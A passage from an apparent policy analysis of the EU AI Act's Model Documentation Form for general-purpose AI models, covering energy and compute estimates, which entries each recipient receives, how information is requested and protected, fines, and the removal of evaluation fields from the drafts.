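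The highest estimate is nearly five times the lowest for the same model, data and number of operations. The estimates with 20 percent utilisation are probably somewhat too high, since chips that are idle much of the time draw less than their maximum power. Part of the range reflects real differences, because a provider with low utilisation does use more electricity. But two providers with identical training runs could also report different figures because one assumed 560 watts and the other 700, or because only one included cooling.

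The first large Apertus model is a similar real case. Its developers report that the main training run took about 6 million chip-hours, which at 560 watts per chip would be about 3,400 MWh. They estimate 5,000 MWh, almost 50 percent more. Their estimate matches the report's realistic training time of 90 days on 4,096 chips, which includes overheads such as interruptions. Either number would be a defensible entry on the form.

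It is also unclear whether the total should include preliminary experiments. For Noor, these experiments used 10.7 MWh and training the main models used 41.6 MWh, so including the experiments would add about a quarter.

Numerical precision also makes it harder to estimate energy from the number of operations. The Commission's guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision. An H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. If the hypothetical model's provider had trained it at 8-bit precision with the same utilisation, the provider would have reported the same FLOP but used roughly half the energy.

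Comparing providers is therefore meaningful only if their descriptions of the method show that they counted the same things. The recommended 100 words are enough to state the type of chip, the power assumed or measured, the overheads and the stages of training included, but the form does not list these points, so providers can leave some out. Without them, a reader should not conclude that a model reported at 6,000 MWh took more electricity to train than one reported at 3,000 MWh, though a twentyfold difference would support that conclusion.

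### When providers can omit the energy figure

Providers can enter "N/A" if a supplier has withheld critical information, but they should rarely need to. A company that rents chips normally knows which type it rented and for how long, because that is what it pays for, and manufacturers publish the maximum power of their chips. The company can use this information to make the same rough estimate as for the hypothetical model. If it does not know the data centre's overheads, the estimate is less accurate but still possible. The German regulator's page *Energy and resource efficiency* (Bundesnetzagentur) likewise explains that providers can use information about computing resources if they do not know a model's energy consumption.

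Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, criticised the final Code for lacking enforceable energy requirements, according to MLex's *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*. Public disclosure is poor. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026), a companion to the MÖVE study of 39 models, found no published training energy figure for 84.6 percent of the models and no description of a measurement method for 79.5 percent. Computation and energy together received the lowest transparency score of any area, 11.5 percent. Some of the models' developers may have the figures in private documents.

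### Energy used in running the model

Inference can use more energy than training. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) notes that Google attributes around three fifths of its machine-learning energy use to inference. On the form, however, providers enter the number of operations needed for a task they choose, such as generating 100,000 tokens, rather than the energy inference uses.

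Oliver and Bommasani justify this in a footnote. They accept that the "energy consumption of the model", which Annex XI requires providers to document, includes inference. But because inference energy depends on "more than just the model itself", they replace it in this entry with information that depends only on the model, namely the computation. Their reading of the Act is broader than that in *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI* (2026), which argues that the Act's documentation duties largely neglect inference energy.

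Inference energy depends on how a model is served as well as on the model itself. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so 100,000 tokens from the hypothetical model take about 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP. An H100 at 40 percent utilisation would do this in 36 seconds and use about 7 watt-hours. But if the model serves only one user at a time, the chips spend most of their time fetching its weights from memory. The weights take up 144 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so they need at least two H100s, which must read all the weights for every token. Generating 100,000 tokens would then take about 36 minutes and up to 840 watt-hours, around 120 times as much energy for the same number of operations.

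Commercial services process many requests together, so their energy use should be between these extremes. Memory remains important, though, because moving data increasingly uses more energy than arithmetic on modern chips (*SweetSpot*, 2026).

The other half of the argument, that computation depends only on the model, is wrong. As *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (2026) explains, part of the computation grows with the square of the text's length, because the model relates each token to those before it. Suppose the hypothetical model has 80 layers with a width of 8,192, a typical design for its size. The form's sample task, "generating 100000 tokens", could mean generating a thousand short answers, which would take about 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP, or one continuous text, which would take roughly twice as much.

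Evidence on whether computation can serve as a proxy for energy use is mixed, largely because researchers hold different things constant. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) compared models from one family, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, using the same amount of input and output text for each. It found an almost perfectly linear relationship between the number of parameters and energy use. This supports the drafters' approach, since the number of operations in dense models is also roughly proportional to the number of parameters.

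The relationship is weaker under more varied conditions. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* reports the energy that models used to complete whole benchmarks, including any reasoning they wrote out. Ranking models by the number of tokens they generated put 18 to 24 percent of pairs in the wrong order, and ranking them by number of parameters was even less accurate. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) compared the number of operations with energy use on two code-analysis tasks and found a correlation on only one. However, the researchers calculated the operations for the longest permitted input, which may explain some of the mismatch.

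A benchmark with a fixed number of tokens also does not measure how many tokens a model needs to answer a question. Two models of the same size could have identical entries on the form even if one is a reasoning model that writes ten times as much as the other to solve the same problem. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* estimated energy per query instead and found a 63-fold difference between the 39 models, with particularly high consumption for reasoning models.

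The provider of a downloadable model could not know how much energy the model uses everywhere it runs, so the drafters had good reason not to require that figure. But they could have required energy measurements for a standard task on standard hardware. Independent projects such as AI Energy Score have shown that this is feasible, according to *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026). Providers already describe the task and hardware on the form, but each chooses its own, so even the numbers of operations are not directly comparable.

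### The missing measurement method

All three methodology fields for computation and energy apply only "in the absence of a delegated act" under Article 53(5). Article 53(5) lets the Commission specify how providers should measure and calculate these figures so that the documentation is "comparable and verifiable". The Commission does not appear to have adopted or formally proposed such an act.

The Commission has planned this since at least November 2024, when its officials said at an online event that they had asked standards bodies to look for a method. Kilian Gross, a head of unit, added that a delegated act could follow as soon as a method existed (Euronews, 2024).

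In April 2026, the Commission opened a consultation on measuring the energy consumption and emissions of AI, as part of a study it had commissioned. Responses were due by 15 May, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). The Commission's position in the consultation differs from the footnote's approach. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the Commission considers data on computing resources, electricity consumption and hardware necessary for a full picture of AI's energy efficiency.

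The study may also lead to an energy label for AI. The Act provides no legal basis for one, according to MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system*. Article 53(5) does, however, already allow the Commission to set a common method for the form's figures.

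## The three recipient columns

No recipient gets the whole form. Crosses in three columns, headed AIO (the AI Office), NCAs (national competent authorities) and DPs (downstream providers), show who can receive each entry. Some of the 36 labelled fields contain several entries with their own crosses, which makes 45 entries in total. The AI Office can receive 35 of them, national authorities 33 and downstream providers 23.

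The table below shows the whole allocation and describes each version where recipients get different versions of the same fact. The crosses are the same in the Word file of the *Model Documentation Form* and in the static copy in the Transparency chapter by Oliver and Bommasani.

| Block | Entry | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General information | Provider's name, model name, both release dates, model dependencies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
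| | Evidence of authenticity | Yes | Yes | – |
| Model properties | Architecture, types of input and output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | Design specifications | Yes | Yes | – |
| | Maximum input size | Yes | – | Yes |
| | Maximum output size | – | – | Yes |
| | Number of parameters | Exact | Range | Range |
| Distribution and licences | Distribution channels | Channels used in the EU, with level of access | Same as AI Office | Channels open to downstream providers |
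| | Licence | Link | Link | Type |
| | Additional assets | Yes | – | Yes |
| Use | Acceptable use policy, intended uses, suitable AI systems | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | Means of integration, required hardware, required software | – | – | Yes |
| Training process | Design of the training process, reasons for the main choices | Yes | Yes | – |
| Data | Types, sources, curation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | Selection, scope, measures against unsuitable data, measures against bias | Yes | Yes | – |
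| | Amount of data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | – |
| Computation | Training time | Days | Range of months | – |
| | Amount of computation | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | – |
| | Method of measurement | Yes | Yes | – |
| Energy | Energy used in training, computation for inference, both methods of measurement | Yes | Yes | – |

Both copies of the form also have a stray row of three crosses, with no entry beside it, between the architecture and the design specifications. The design specifications have their own crosses, which exclude downstream providers, but the stray row is easy to misread as permission to give those providers the specifications.

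### What each recipient learns

All three recipients get 14 of the entries. These cover the identity of the model and its provider, the model's intended uses, the types of data it was trained on, and where the data came from. They also get the description of data curation, which is perhaps the most revealing information a downstream provider receives because it can cover how the developer filtered and augmented its data.

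Another 15 entries are for both kinds of authority but not for downstream providers. They include the design of the training process and the reasons behind it, the measures against bias and unsuitable data, and everything in the energy block. Downstream providers get nothing from the blocks on training, computation and energy.

Six entries are only for downstream providers. Most cover practical details, such as the software versions a model needs, that an official would rarely have reason to look up. But they also include the instructions for integration, so an authority would have to ask for those separately to check whether a provider gave its customers adequate instructions.

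A few of the crosses are hard to explain. Evidence of authenticity, such as a secure hash, is for the authorities only, although the companies that download a model have the most obvious use for it. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) would have made this evidence available to downstream providers too. Leaving them out matters little if the provider publishes its hashes, but the form does not require this.

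The authorities get a link to the licence, but the companies that must obey it get only a description of its type. A company will normally see the full terms when it downloads the model or signs up for it, so the description is mainly useful for comparing models beforehand.

Data curation and measures against bias can overlap, although the form marks them for different recipients. A model provider that removes pages containing ethnic slurs could describe this step under data curation, which downstream providers can read, or under measures against bias, which they cannot. Two model providers could therefore take the same step and fill in the form correctly, but tell their customers different amounts about it.

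The completed form contains all three versions of the documentation, so a provider must remove some entries before it sends the file to a customer. In the third draft, Oliver and Bommasani included a button to produce a PDF with only the entries for downstream providers. The published Word file has no such button. A provider that sends a customer the complete file by mistake would disclose the model's exact parameter count and its reasons for training the model the way it did.

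### Facts recorded at two levels of precision

For four facts, the provider fills in both a precise entry and a coarser one. The AI Office always gets the precise entry:

- The number of parameters, to at least two significant figures. National authorities and downstream providers get one of the eight ranges.
- The amount of data, to at least two significant figures. National authorities get at least one.
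- Training time, in wall-clock days and hardware days. National authorities get one of four ranges: less than one month, one to three months, three to six months, or more than six months.
- The amount of computation used in training, to at least two significant figures. National authorities get its order of magnitude.

Only the parameter count has a version for downstream providers. They receive no figure for the other three.

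The precise entries are sometimes still rough. The AI Office might receive the same figure, 5 × 10^1 wall-clock days, for a model that took 46 days to train and one that took 54. The hardware days, which it also receives, are more useful because it can use them to check the provider's figure for computation. A national authority that knows only that training lasted one to three months can't make that check.

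The coarser entries vary in precision. The range of 50 to 100 billion parameters narrows a model's size to within a factor of two, while an order of magnitude covers a factor of ten.

### Three views of the same model

The hypothetical model from the calculations of computation and energy has 72 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens. If its provider gives only the minimum precision, the three recipients see the following figures:

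| | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7.2 × 10^10 | 50–100 billion | 50–100 billion |
| Amount of training data | 1.5 × 10^13 tokens | 2 × 10^13 tokens | – |
| Training time | 5 × 10^1 wall-clock days, 2 × 10^5 H100-days | 1–3 months | – |
| Computation used in training | 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP | – |
| Energy used in training | 3,200 MWh | 3,200 MWh | – |
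| Computation to generate 100,000 tokens in short answers | 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP | – |

The AI Office has enough to check the reported computation with the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

A national regulator, such as Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, gets less precise information. Rounding to one significant figure makes the training data look a third larger than it was. The energy figures, however, are as precise as the AI Office's, because each energy entry has only one version.

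This makes the parameter range less effective than it looks. At two operations per parameter per token, 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP for 100,000 tokens implies 70 billion parameters, close to the true 72 billion. The calculation works only for a dense model and a task with short answers. For a mixture-of-experts model, it gives the number of active parameters instead of the total. Where it works, a national authority can closely estimate the number that the range was supposed to hide. Downstream providers can't, because they don't receive the inference figure.

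A downstream provider knows that the model has between 50 and 100 billion parameters, and can see from the public training summary that the model was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens. If the provider also knows that the model is dense, it can work out that training took at least 3 × 10^24 FLOP, but it can't work out an upper limit.

### An order of magnitude and the systemic-risk threshold

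National authorities may not be able to tell from the order of magnitude of its training compute whether a model is above the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because the form does not specify how the provider should write the number.

One way is to write the figure in scientific notation and keep only the power of ten. The hypothetical model's 6.5 × 10^24 then becomes 10^24, and only models at or above the threshold become 10^25 or more. An official could tell which side of the threshold a model is on unless it is at exactly 10^25, which is unlikely.

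The other way is to round to the nearest power of ten. On a logarithmic scale, 6.5 × 10^24 is closer to 10^25 than to 10^24, so the provider would enter 10^25, as would the provider of any model trained with between about 3.2 × 10^24 and 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The official would see the same entry for the hypothetical model, which is below the threshold, as for a model trained with three times the threshold.

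The form's examples do not answer the question. The example for national authorities is 10^24 FLOP and the one for the AI Office is 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so they evidently describe different models.

The official can estimate training compute from other entries by combining the 70 billion parameters recovered from the inference figure with the 2 × 10^13 tokens. Allowing for rounding in both numbers, the total is between about 6 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model is close to the threshold and probably below it, but the official can't be certain. The AI Office has the precise figure, and a national authority that needs it could ask. It would not have to ask if the instructions included a sentence on how to round.

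### The mismatch between input and output sizes

The form seems to contain a mistake about who receives the maximum sizes of a model's inputs and outputs. The AI Office and downstream providers get the maximum input size, but only downstream providers get the maximum output size. National authorities get neither. The PDF's text is easy to misread here because the crosses for the types of output and for their maximum size are stacked in the same cells, but the Word file is clear enough to confirm that the mismatch is in the form itself.

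The AI Act partly explains this. Annex XII, on the European Commission's website, includes the "maximum size" of inputs and outputs in the information for downstream providers. The corresponding point in Annex XI, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers only their type and format. Giving the output size only to downstream providers is therefore consistent with the annexes, but the AI Office's cross for the input size goes beyond them.

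In the second draft, both the authorities and downstream providers would have received the size limits for inputs and outputs. The drafters may later have cut the authorities' entries to match Annex XI and overlooked one cross, though they have not said so. As a result, the AI Office would learn how much text a model can take in but not how long its answers can be. This has little practical effect because the office can ask the provider for the missing limit.

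### How the drafters arrived at graded disclosure

The second draft had only two columns, one for the AI Office and national authorities together and one for downstream providers. Each fact was to be given at a single level of precision. Downstream providers would have received the exact number of parameters, including the number active during inference. They would not have received the figures for data, computation or energy, so the choice to withhold those figures from them predates the three-column form.

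In their joint *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, model providers objected to the level of detail. They argued that parameter counts are trade secrets, proposed "predefined model categorization bands" instead, and wanted the Code to take account of the different roles of the AI Office, national authorities and downstream providers. Google's German subsidiary sent the paper to the federal digital ministry on 25 February 2025, according to its entry in Germany's official lobbying register, the Lobbyregister (2025). A week earlier it had sent the finance ministry a *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, which also recommends bands and warns that detailed disclosure of parameters and training infrastructure would create security vulnerabilities.

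The third draft followed in March, with three columns and the eight parameter ranges, but it still had only one version of the entries for data, training time and computation. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft then asked for ranges instead of exact numbers for the amount of data. Its German subsidiary sent the paper to the economics ministry in April, according to the Lobbyregister. In the final form, the drafters added coarser versions of all three entries, but only for national authorities. The AI Office still gets the amount of data to two significant figures.

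The order of events suggests, but does not prove, that the companies influenced the form. The ODI and other civil society organisations worried that the final round of drafting had concentrated on model providers and may have weakened the standard as a result. But the form still includes two items that Microsoft had also asked the drafters to drop, the methods for generating synthetic data and the computation needed for inference.

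### The case for showing recipients different amounts

The main argument is about trade secrets. Boniface de Champris of CCIA, a technology lobby group, told Euronews that the third draft's transparency and copyright obligations would threaten them. The concern is most reasonable for disclosure to downstream providers. A popular model may have thousands of them, some may be developing competing models, and the original provider would struggle to identify which one had leaked a figure. A competitor could combine exact figures for parameters, data and computation to work out how large a training run it needed to match the model.

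Anyone who downloads a model's weights can count its parameters, so the range conceals the exact number mainly for models that customers can reach only through an API, and only if the developer has not published it.

Trade secrets are a weaker reason to give national authorities less than the AI Office, because Article 78 of the Act binds both to confidentiality. Information is arguably safer with one office than with the authorities of 27 member states, but those authorities can already receive up to about 600 words on how a provider trained its model and why. A competitor would probably learn more from that than from knowing whether training took 46 days or 80.

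There is also an argument based on what recipients need. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, advised the AI Office that "transparency is not a one-size-fits-all approach" and that too much information can overwhelm recipients. Microsoft similarly warned in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* that some details could confuse downstream providers. Its example was a list of the high-risk systems in which a model may be used, an entry the final form no longer includes.

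Recipients' needs explain some of the crosses well. A company building a customer-service chatbot has to know what hardware the model runs on, but it doesn't need to know how many chips were used to train it. National authorities supervise AI systems rather than models, so the coarser figures should rarely hinder them. An official examining a recruitment tool is unlikely to reach a different conclusion because the underlying model was trained on 15 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion.

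### The case against

The argument that downstream providers don't need the information is less convincing for other entries. The appliedAI Institute for Europe, a German non-profit, argues in *Toward a Code of Practice for GPAI Models that supports Downstream providers*, its response to the third draft, that start-ups, smaller companies and public institutions will probably make up most of the EU's downstream providers. They depend on mostly foreign model providers and have little bargaining power to obtain information that the Code does not guarantee.

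The institute objected that downstream providers would not receive information on the model's architecture, data management or energy use. It feared that without this information some providers, especially those building high-risk systems, would be unable to comply with the AI Act. A developer might publish the same facts elsewhere, but customers would have more reason to trust them if they were part of the Code's documentation. The final form partly meets this criticism by giving downstream providers a general description of the architecture and of data curation, but information on energy use still goes only to the authorities.

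Hugging Face's *Comments on the Third Code of Practice Draft* (2025) raised similar concerns about energy and about the measures developers take against personal or prohibited data. It argued that companies could use this information to decide where they can safely deploy a model and what further tests to run. It also expressed regret that downstream providers would no longer learn the composition of the training data, since knowing this would help them avoid *data contamination*, in which a model's test score is misleadingly high because it was trained on the questions. The final form shows downstream providers which kinds of source a developer used, but a tick beside "Web crawling" does not help them determine whether the model was trained on a particular test.

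The Act generally treats tools for screening job applications, for example, as high-risk. A company that builds such a tool must deal with any discrimination by it, but the form does not entitle the company to the model provider's description of measures against bias. A national authority that later examines the tool can obtain that description, so the authority may know more about the origins of a bias than the company that has to correct it.

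The description covers what the provider did to its data rather than how the model behaves, so it would not replace the company's own tests. But if the provider had checked only English text for bias, for example, a company screening applications in Polish would know where to test most carefully. The company can ask for additional information it needs to understand the model's limitations, but it would first have to realise that something was missing.

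Secrecy is a poor reason for this restriction. A competitor could learn more about building a model from the description of data curation, which downstream providers already receive. The appliedAI Institute suggested that if trade secrets or security justified withholding an entry, the drafters should say so publicly so that others could debate the reasons. The published chapter includes general rules on confidentiality but no explanation of the individual crosses.

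## How information is requested, delivered and protected

Providers keep the Model Documentation themselves rather than filing it with anyone, and release parts of it when the rules require. Downstream providers should get the entries meant for them without asking. The AI Office must request the entries it needs, and national authorities must go through the AI Office.

### Downstream providers

A note at the top of the form tells providers to make the downstream entries available "proactively". The note doesn't prescribe a method, so a provider could publish the entries, show them to customers at sign-up or send a file. Customers don't have to explain why they want them. Under Measure 1.2 of the Transparency chapter, signatories must also publish contact details by the time they place a model on the market, so that downstream providers and the AI Office can request information. These contact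 details may matter most to a company that is still choosing between models and has no account with any provider.

A downstream provider can also request information that is not on the form if it needs it to understand the capabilities and limitations relevant to its own system and to comply with the AI Act. The signatory must supply the information within a reasonable time, and no later than 14 days after receiving the request except in "exceptional circumstances", which the Transparency chapter does not define. The chapter also lets signatories protect trade secrets, so a signatory could reply on the fourteenth day that the information is confidential.

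The third draft set no fixed deadline and only committed signatories to act "in a timely manner", but it did not require downstream providers to request the additional information. The final version sets signatories a deadline, but downstream providers now have to work out for themselves what information they are missing and request it.

The 14-day limit comes from the Code, not the Act, so it does not apply to providers that haven't signed the Transparency chapter. A downstream provider that gets no answer can complain to the Commission under Article 89(2) of the Act, whether or not the model's provider has signed. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that complainants must identify themselves, show that they qualify as downstream providers, and give reasons. The channel is for providers of systems "built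 on" a model. A company that has only considered using a model can request information under the Code but may not be able to complain if the request fails.

### The AI Office

The AI Office requests information under Article 91 of the Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for a wrong answer. The AI Office can ask for the documentation the provider has drawn up or for any additional information it needs to assess compliance, including facts the form does not cover. The scientific panel of independent experts set up under the Act can also ask the Commission to send a request.

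According to the form, requests will cover only items "strictly necessary" for the AI Office's tasks at the time. A voluntary code cannot limit a regulator's legal powers, but Article 78 of the Act contains a similar restriction. That restriction should prevent the AI Office from collecting forms just in case they become useful. The office can probably still request a whole form to check that a provider has documented everything it should, since it could hardly check this from extracts.

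Article 91 sets no minimum or maximum time for an answer. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, allows a provider to ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline. The Commission then considers whether the delay would harm its investigation. A provider's lawyers may answer for it, but the provider remains responsible for any errors.

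For the most advanced models, the AI Office prefers to hold "technical compliance dialogues", in which it discusses a provider's practices with the provider directly, before making a formal request. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the office may use its formal powers when these dialogues are not sufficient.

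### National authorities

Article 53 entitles national authorities to request the documentation, but under the Code they send their requests to the AI Office, which then asks the provider. This is probably because Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive powers to enforce the obligations of model providers. A national authority can still write to a provider directly. It is unclear whether a provider that ignored the letter would breach Article 53, but only the Commission could penalise the provider.

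The Act has two procedures for national requests:

- **Article 75(3)** is for an authority that cannot finish investigating a high-risk AI system because it lacks information about the underlying model. The authority must first have made "all appropriate efforts" to get the information. The AI Office then has to supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days.
- **Article 88(2)** lets an authority ask the Commission to use its powers over model providers where this is necessary and proportionate for the authority's work. As reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 88*, it is not limited to high-risk systems, but it sets no deadline and does not oblige the Commission to agree.

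Only market surveillance authorities, which check products on the market, can use either procedure. This excludes notifying authorities, which oversee the bodies that certify products, although the form's column for national competent authorities also covers them.

The Digital Omnibus replaced paragraph 1 of Article 75 and added several new paragraphs, but left paragraph 3 unchanged (Council of the EU, 2026). With some exceptions, the AI Office now has sole responsibility for AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the model. If a national authority suspects that such a system breaks the rules, it can ask the AI Office to assess it, and the office has four months to say that it will act or explain why it won't. Article 75(3) is therefore mainly useful when the model and the system come from different companies, which is also the case the Code singles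 out.

### Example: a recruitment system

Suppose a market surveillance authority receives complaints that a tool for ranking job applications disadvantages older people. The tool's developer built it on another company's model. The requirements for high-risk systems of this kind apply from 2 December 2027, and systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. The example therefore assumes that the tool was launched in 2028. The investigation could proceed as follows:

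1. The authority asks the tool's developer for its own documentation and for the entries it received from the model provider. These describe the types of training data and how the provider curated them, but not its measures against bias.
2. The developer asks the model provider for the missing description. The provider, a signatory, replies within 14 days but refuses on the grounds that the information is a trade secret.
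3. The authority asks the model provider directly, without success. It then sends the AI Office a request under Article 75(3), explaining what it has tried and why it cannot finish without the information.
4. The AI Office sends the model provider a request for two entries, on data selection and on measures against bias. It would struggle to justify asking for the energy used in training.
5. The provider answers, and the AI Office passes on what it considers relevant.

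The 30 days probably run from the authority's request. If the AI Office takes a week to prepare its own request and another week to review the answer, the provider has 16 days to respond.

A national authority might receive more than the items marked with a cross in its column of the form. The crosses are not a legal limit because, according to the European Commission's *Article 75* page, the AI Office can share "any information" it considers relevant to whether the AI system complies.

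The description of bias measures covers only the training data, so the authority would still have to test the tool itself, for instance with matched applications that differ only in age. The model provider's answer is more useful for working out where the problem comes from and who can fix it.

A good contract could have made much of this procedure unnecessary. As amended by the Omnibus, Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its AI model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The tool's developer could have insisted on the bias description before signing, if it had enough bargaining power.

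### Fines for missing or wrong answers

A provider that intentionally or negligently ignores a request under Article 91, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, faces the same maximum fine as one that never documented its model. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the maximum for all these infringements is 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Fines must be proportionate, but the limit is €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €20 million, which is three quarters of that turnover.

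*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum fine of 1 percent or €7.5 million for failing to comply with information requests, but Article 101 contains no such lower maximum.

The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written response before imposing a fine. The provider can challenge the fine at the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission normally has five years from the infringement to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts this period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court.

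### Keeping the record

The Code sets no deadline for updating the Model Documentation when facts change. Signatories keep old versions for ten years from the day they place the model on the market. In the third draft, this period began only when the provider withdrew the model.

The difference is largest for models with a long commercial life. If a provider sells a model from 2026 to 2033, it must keep old versions of the documentation until 2036, whereas the third draft would have required it to keep them until 2043. The Commission could fine the provider until at least 2038 for an infringement that ended in 2033, but after 2036 the provider might no longer have the versions that would prove or disprove the infringement. Measure 1.3 also requires signatories to retain the information as evidence of compliance, but doesn't specify for how long.

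The final rule is easier to apply because the provider knows the end date from the start. It also works better for models with downloadable weights. Copies of such a model remain in circulation after the provider stops distributing it, so it is hard to say when the model has left the market.

Besides quality control, Measure 1.3 requires signatories to protect the documentation from "unintended alterations". They can choose how to do this, for example by restricting who can edit the file and recording each change.

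### Confidentiality

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* page, the authorities must keep trade secrets confidential, have adequate cybersecurity, and delete data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. The AI Office therefore cannot keep a permanent archive of forms. The Commission and member states may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only where necessary and under agreements that guarantee adequate confidentiality.

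It is less clear whether downstream providers must keep the information confidential. In their introduction to the final chapter, Oliver and Bommasani write that all recipients must do so. But the confidentiality note on the form names only the AI Office and national authorities, whereas the note in the third draft also named downstream providers. Article 78 covers anyone "involved in the application of this Regulation", and it is debatable whether this includes a company that merely buys access to a model. A model provider worried about leaks should put a confidentiality clause in its contracts.

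Some confidential information can also reach outsiders during proceedings to impose a fine. If the Commission's file on one company contains another company's documents, the first company's external lawyers and technical experts can normally read them in full, under strict terms. The first company itself sees only versions without the trade secrets. The Commission may require the company that supplied the documents to mark what is confidential, and may treat unmarked information as not confidential.

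### Publication

Measure 1.2 encourages signatories to "consider" publishing all or part of the documentation. A signatory that considers publication and decides against it still complies. Oliver and Bommasani do not explain why they did not require publication, but such a requirement would have gone beyond the Act, which requires a public summary only of the training content.

Publishing at least the entries meant for downstream providers would often make sense. The model's provider would no longer have to send them to each customer, and companies could compare models before contacting anyone. Protecting trade secrets is a weak reason to withhold these entries, since a popular model's provider must give them to thousands of companies anyway.

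### Who checks an unrequested form

The only check the Transparency chapter requires is the signatory's own quality control. It does not require an independent audit, and the AI Office does not have to approve a provider's documentation before the provider launches a model. No authority routinely checks a form it has not requested.

Customers will soon find out if the hardware requirements or the maximum input size are wrong, but they never see the entries on bias or energy. An employee who knows that those entries are false can report this anonymously through the Commission's whistleblower tool.

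Once the AI Office has a form, it can check the figures for computation and training time against each other. If it has not gathered enough information to assess compliance, it can evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*. The Commission can demand access to the model's weights for this purpose, which would be enough to count the parameters. To check how much electricity training took or why the developers chose a particular design, the office would need other evidence, such as electricity records or internal documents from the time.

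A false entry in the form can breach the Act even if nobody has requested the form, but the provider has little to fear if a request is unlikely. Before the enforcement powers took effect, Christoph suggested that the AI Office could ask all signatories to show how they were meeting their commitments, instead of waiting for something to go wrong. This would reveal gaps early, but Christoph also considers the office badly understaffed. He cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Checking a few randomly chosen forms each year would take less work and still give every provider a reason to keep its form accurate.

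## Evaluation and testing: what the form leaves out

The published Model Documentation Form has no field for how a provider evaluated its model or for the results. It touches on testing only in the data section, which covers testing and validation data as well as training data, and in the entry for additional released assets, which gives "model evaluation code" as an example. An official can therefore learn from the form how many test questions a provider used and how it obtained them, but not how many the model answered correctly.

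The form also has no field for a model's known limitations. The closest fields cover prohibited uses and unsuitable AI systems, but providers can describe intended uses and suitable systems instead.

### How the evaluation fields disappeared

The earlier drafts did cover evaluation. The drafters removed it in two steps, first for most models and then for the most capable ones.

| Version | All models | Models with systemic risk |
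|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Tests and their results, or a statement that the provider did no testing | Also the items in Section 2 of Annex XI and evidence from risk assessments |
| Second draft, December 2024 | All tests and test results | Also evaluation results from risk assessments, which the Model Report could cover |
| Third draft, March 2025 | No entry | Four free-text entries on the form |
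| Final version, July 2025 | No entry | No entry on the form; Measure 10.1 and the Model Report instead |

In the first draft, the documentation for all models included testing processes and results, as DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* (2024) confirms. This information was for the authorities only. Providers that had done no testing would have had to say so, which would have let officials distinguish an untested model from one with incomplete documentation.

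The drafters then ran a survey, which drew 354 submissions. COMMUNIA, an association that promotes the public domain, reproduces the questions in its response, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Model providers could select from 15 topics, including "Testing process", to indicate which would be costliest to document, which they already published, which they recorded internally for business purposes, and which they would prefer the Code not to encourage them to publish. The responses are confidential, so outsiders don't know how providers answered about testing.

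The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* kept the entry and widened it to "a description of all tests and test results", again only for the authorities. Taken literally, this would have required a developer that ran 20 tests on each of 100 intermediate versions of a model to describe 2,000 results. The new wording also no longer mentioned providers that had done no testing.

The row on testing in the second draft's table referred only to Article 53(1)(a), while every other row referred to Annex XI or Annex XII. At that stage, the drafters apparently believed that the article required test results from every provider, even though the annexes did not list them for every model.

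In the third draft, Oliver and Bommasani replaced the table with the first version of the form and left out the row on testing. They added a block that only providers of models with systemic risk had to complete:

- **Evaluation:** strategies, criteria, metrics, results and the method for identifying limitations.
- **Adversarial testing:** measures for internal or external testing, such as *red teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.
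- **Model adaptations:** measures such as alignment and fine-tuning.
- **System architecture:** how the software components around the model work together.

An earlier draft of the form included a block that closely followed the wording of Section 2 of Annex XI. Providers could leave out anything on evaluation, adversarial testing or adaptations that was already in the Model Report, the separate safety report on a model with systemic risk. Oliver and Bommasani removed the whole block from the published version.

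### The drafters' reasons

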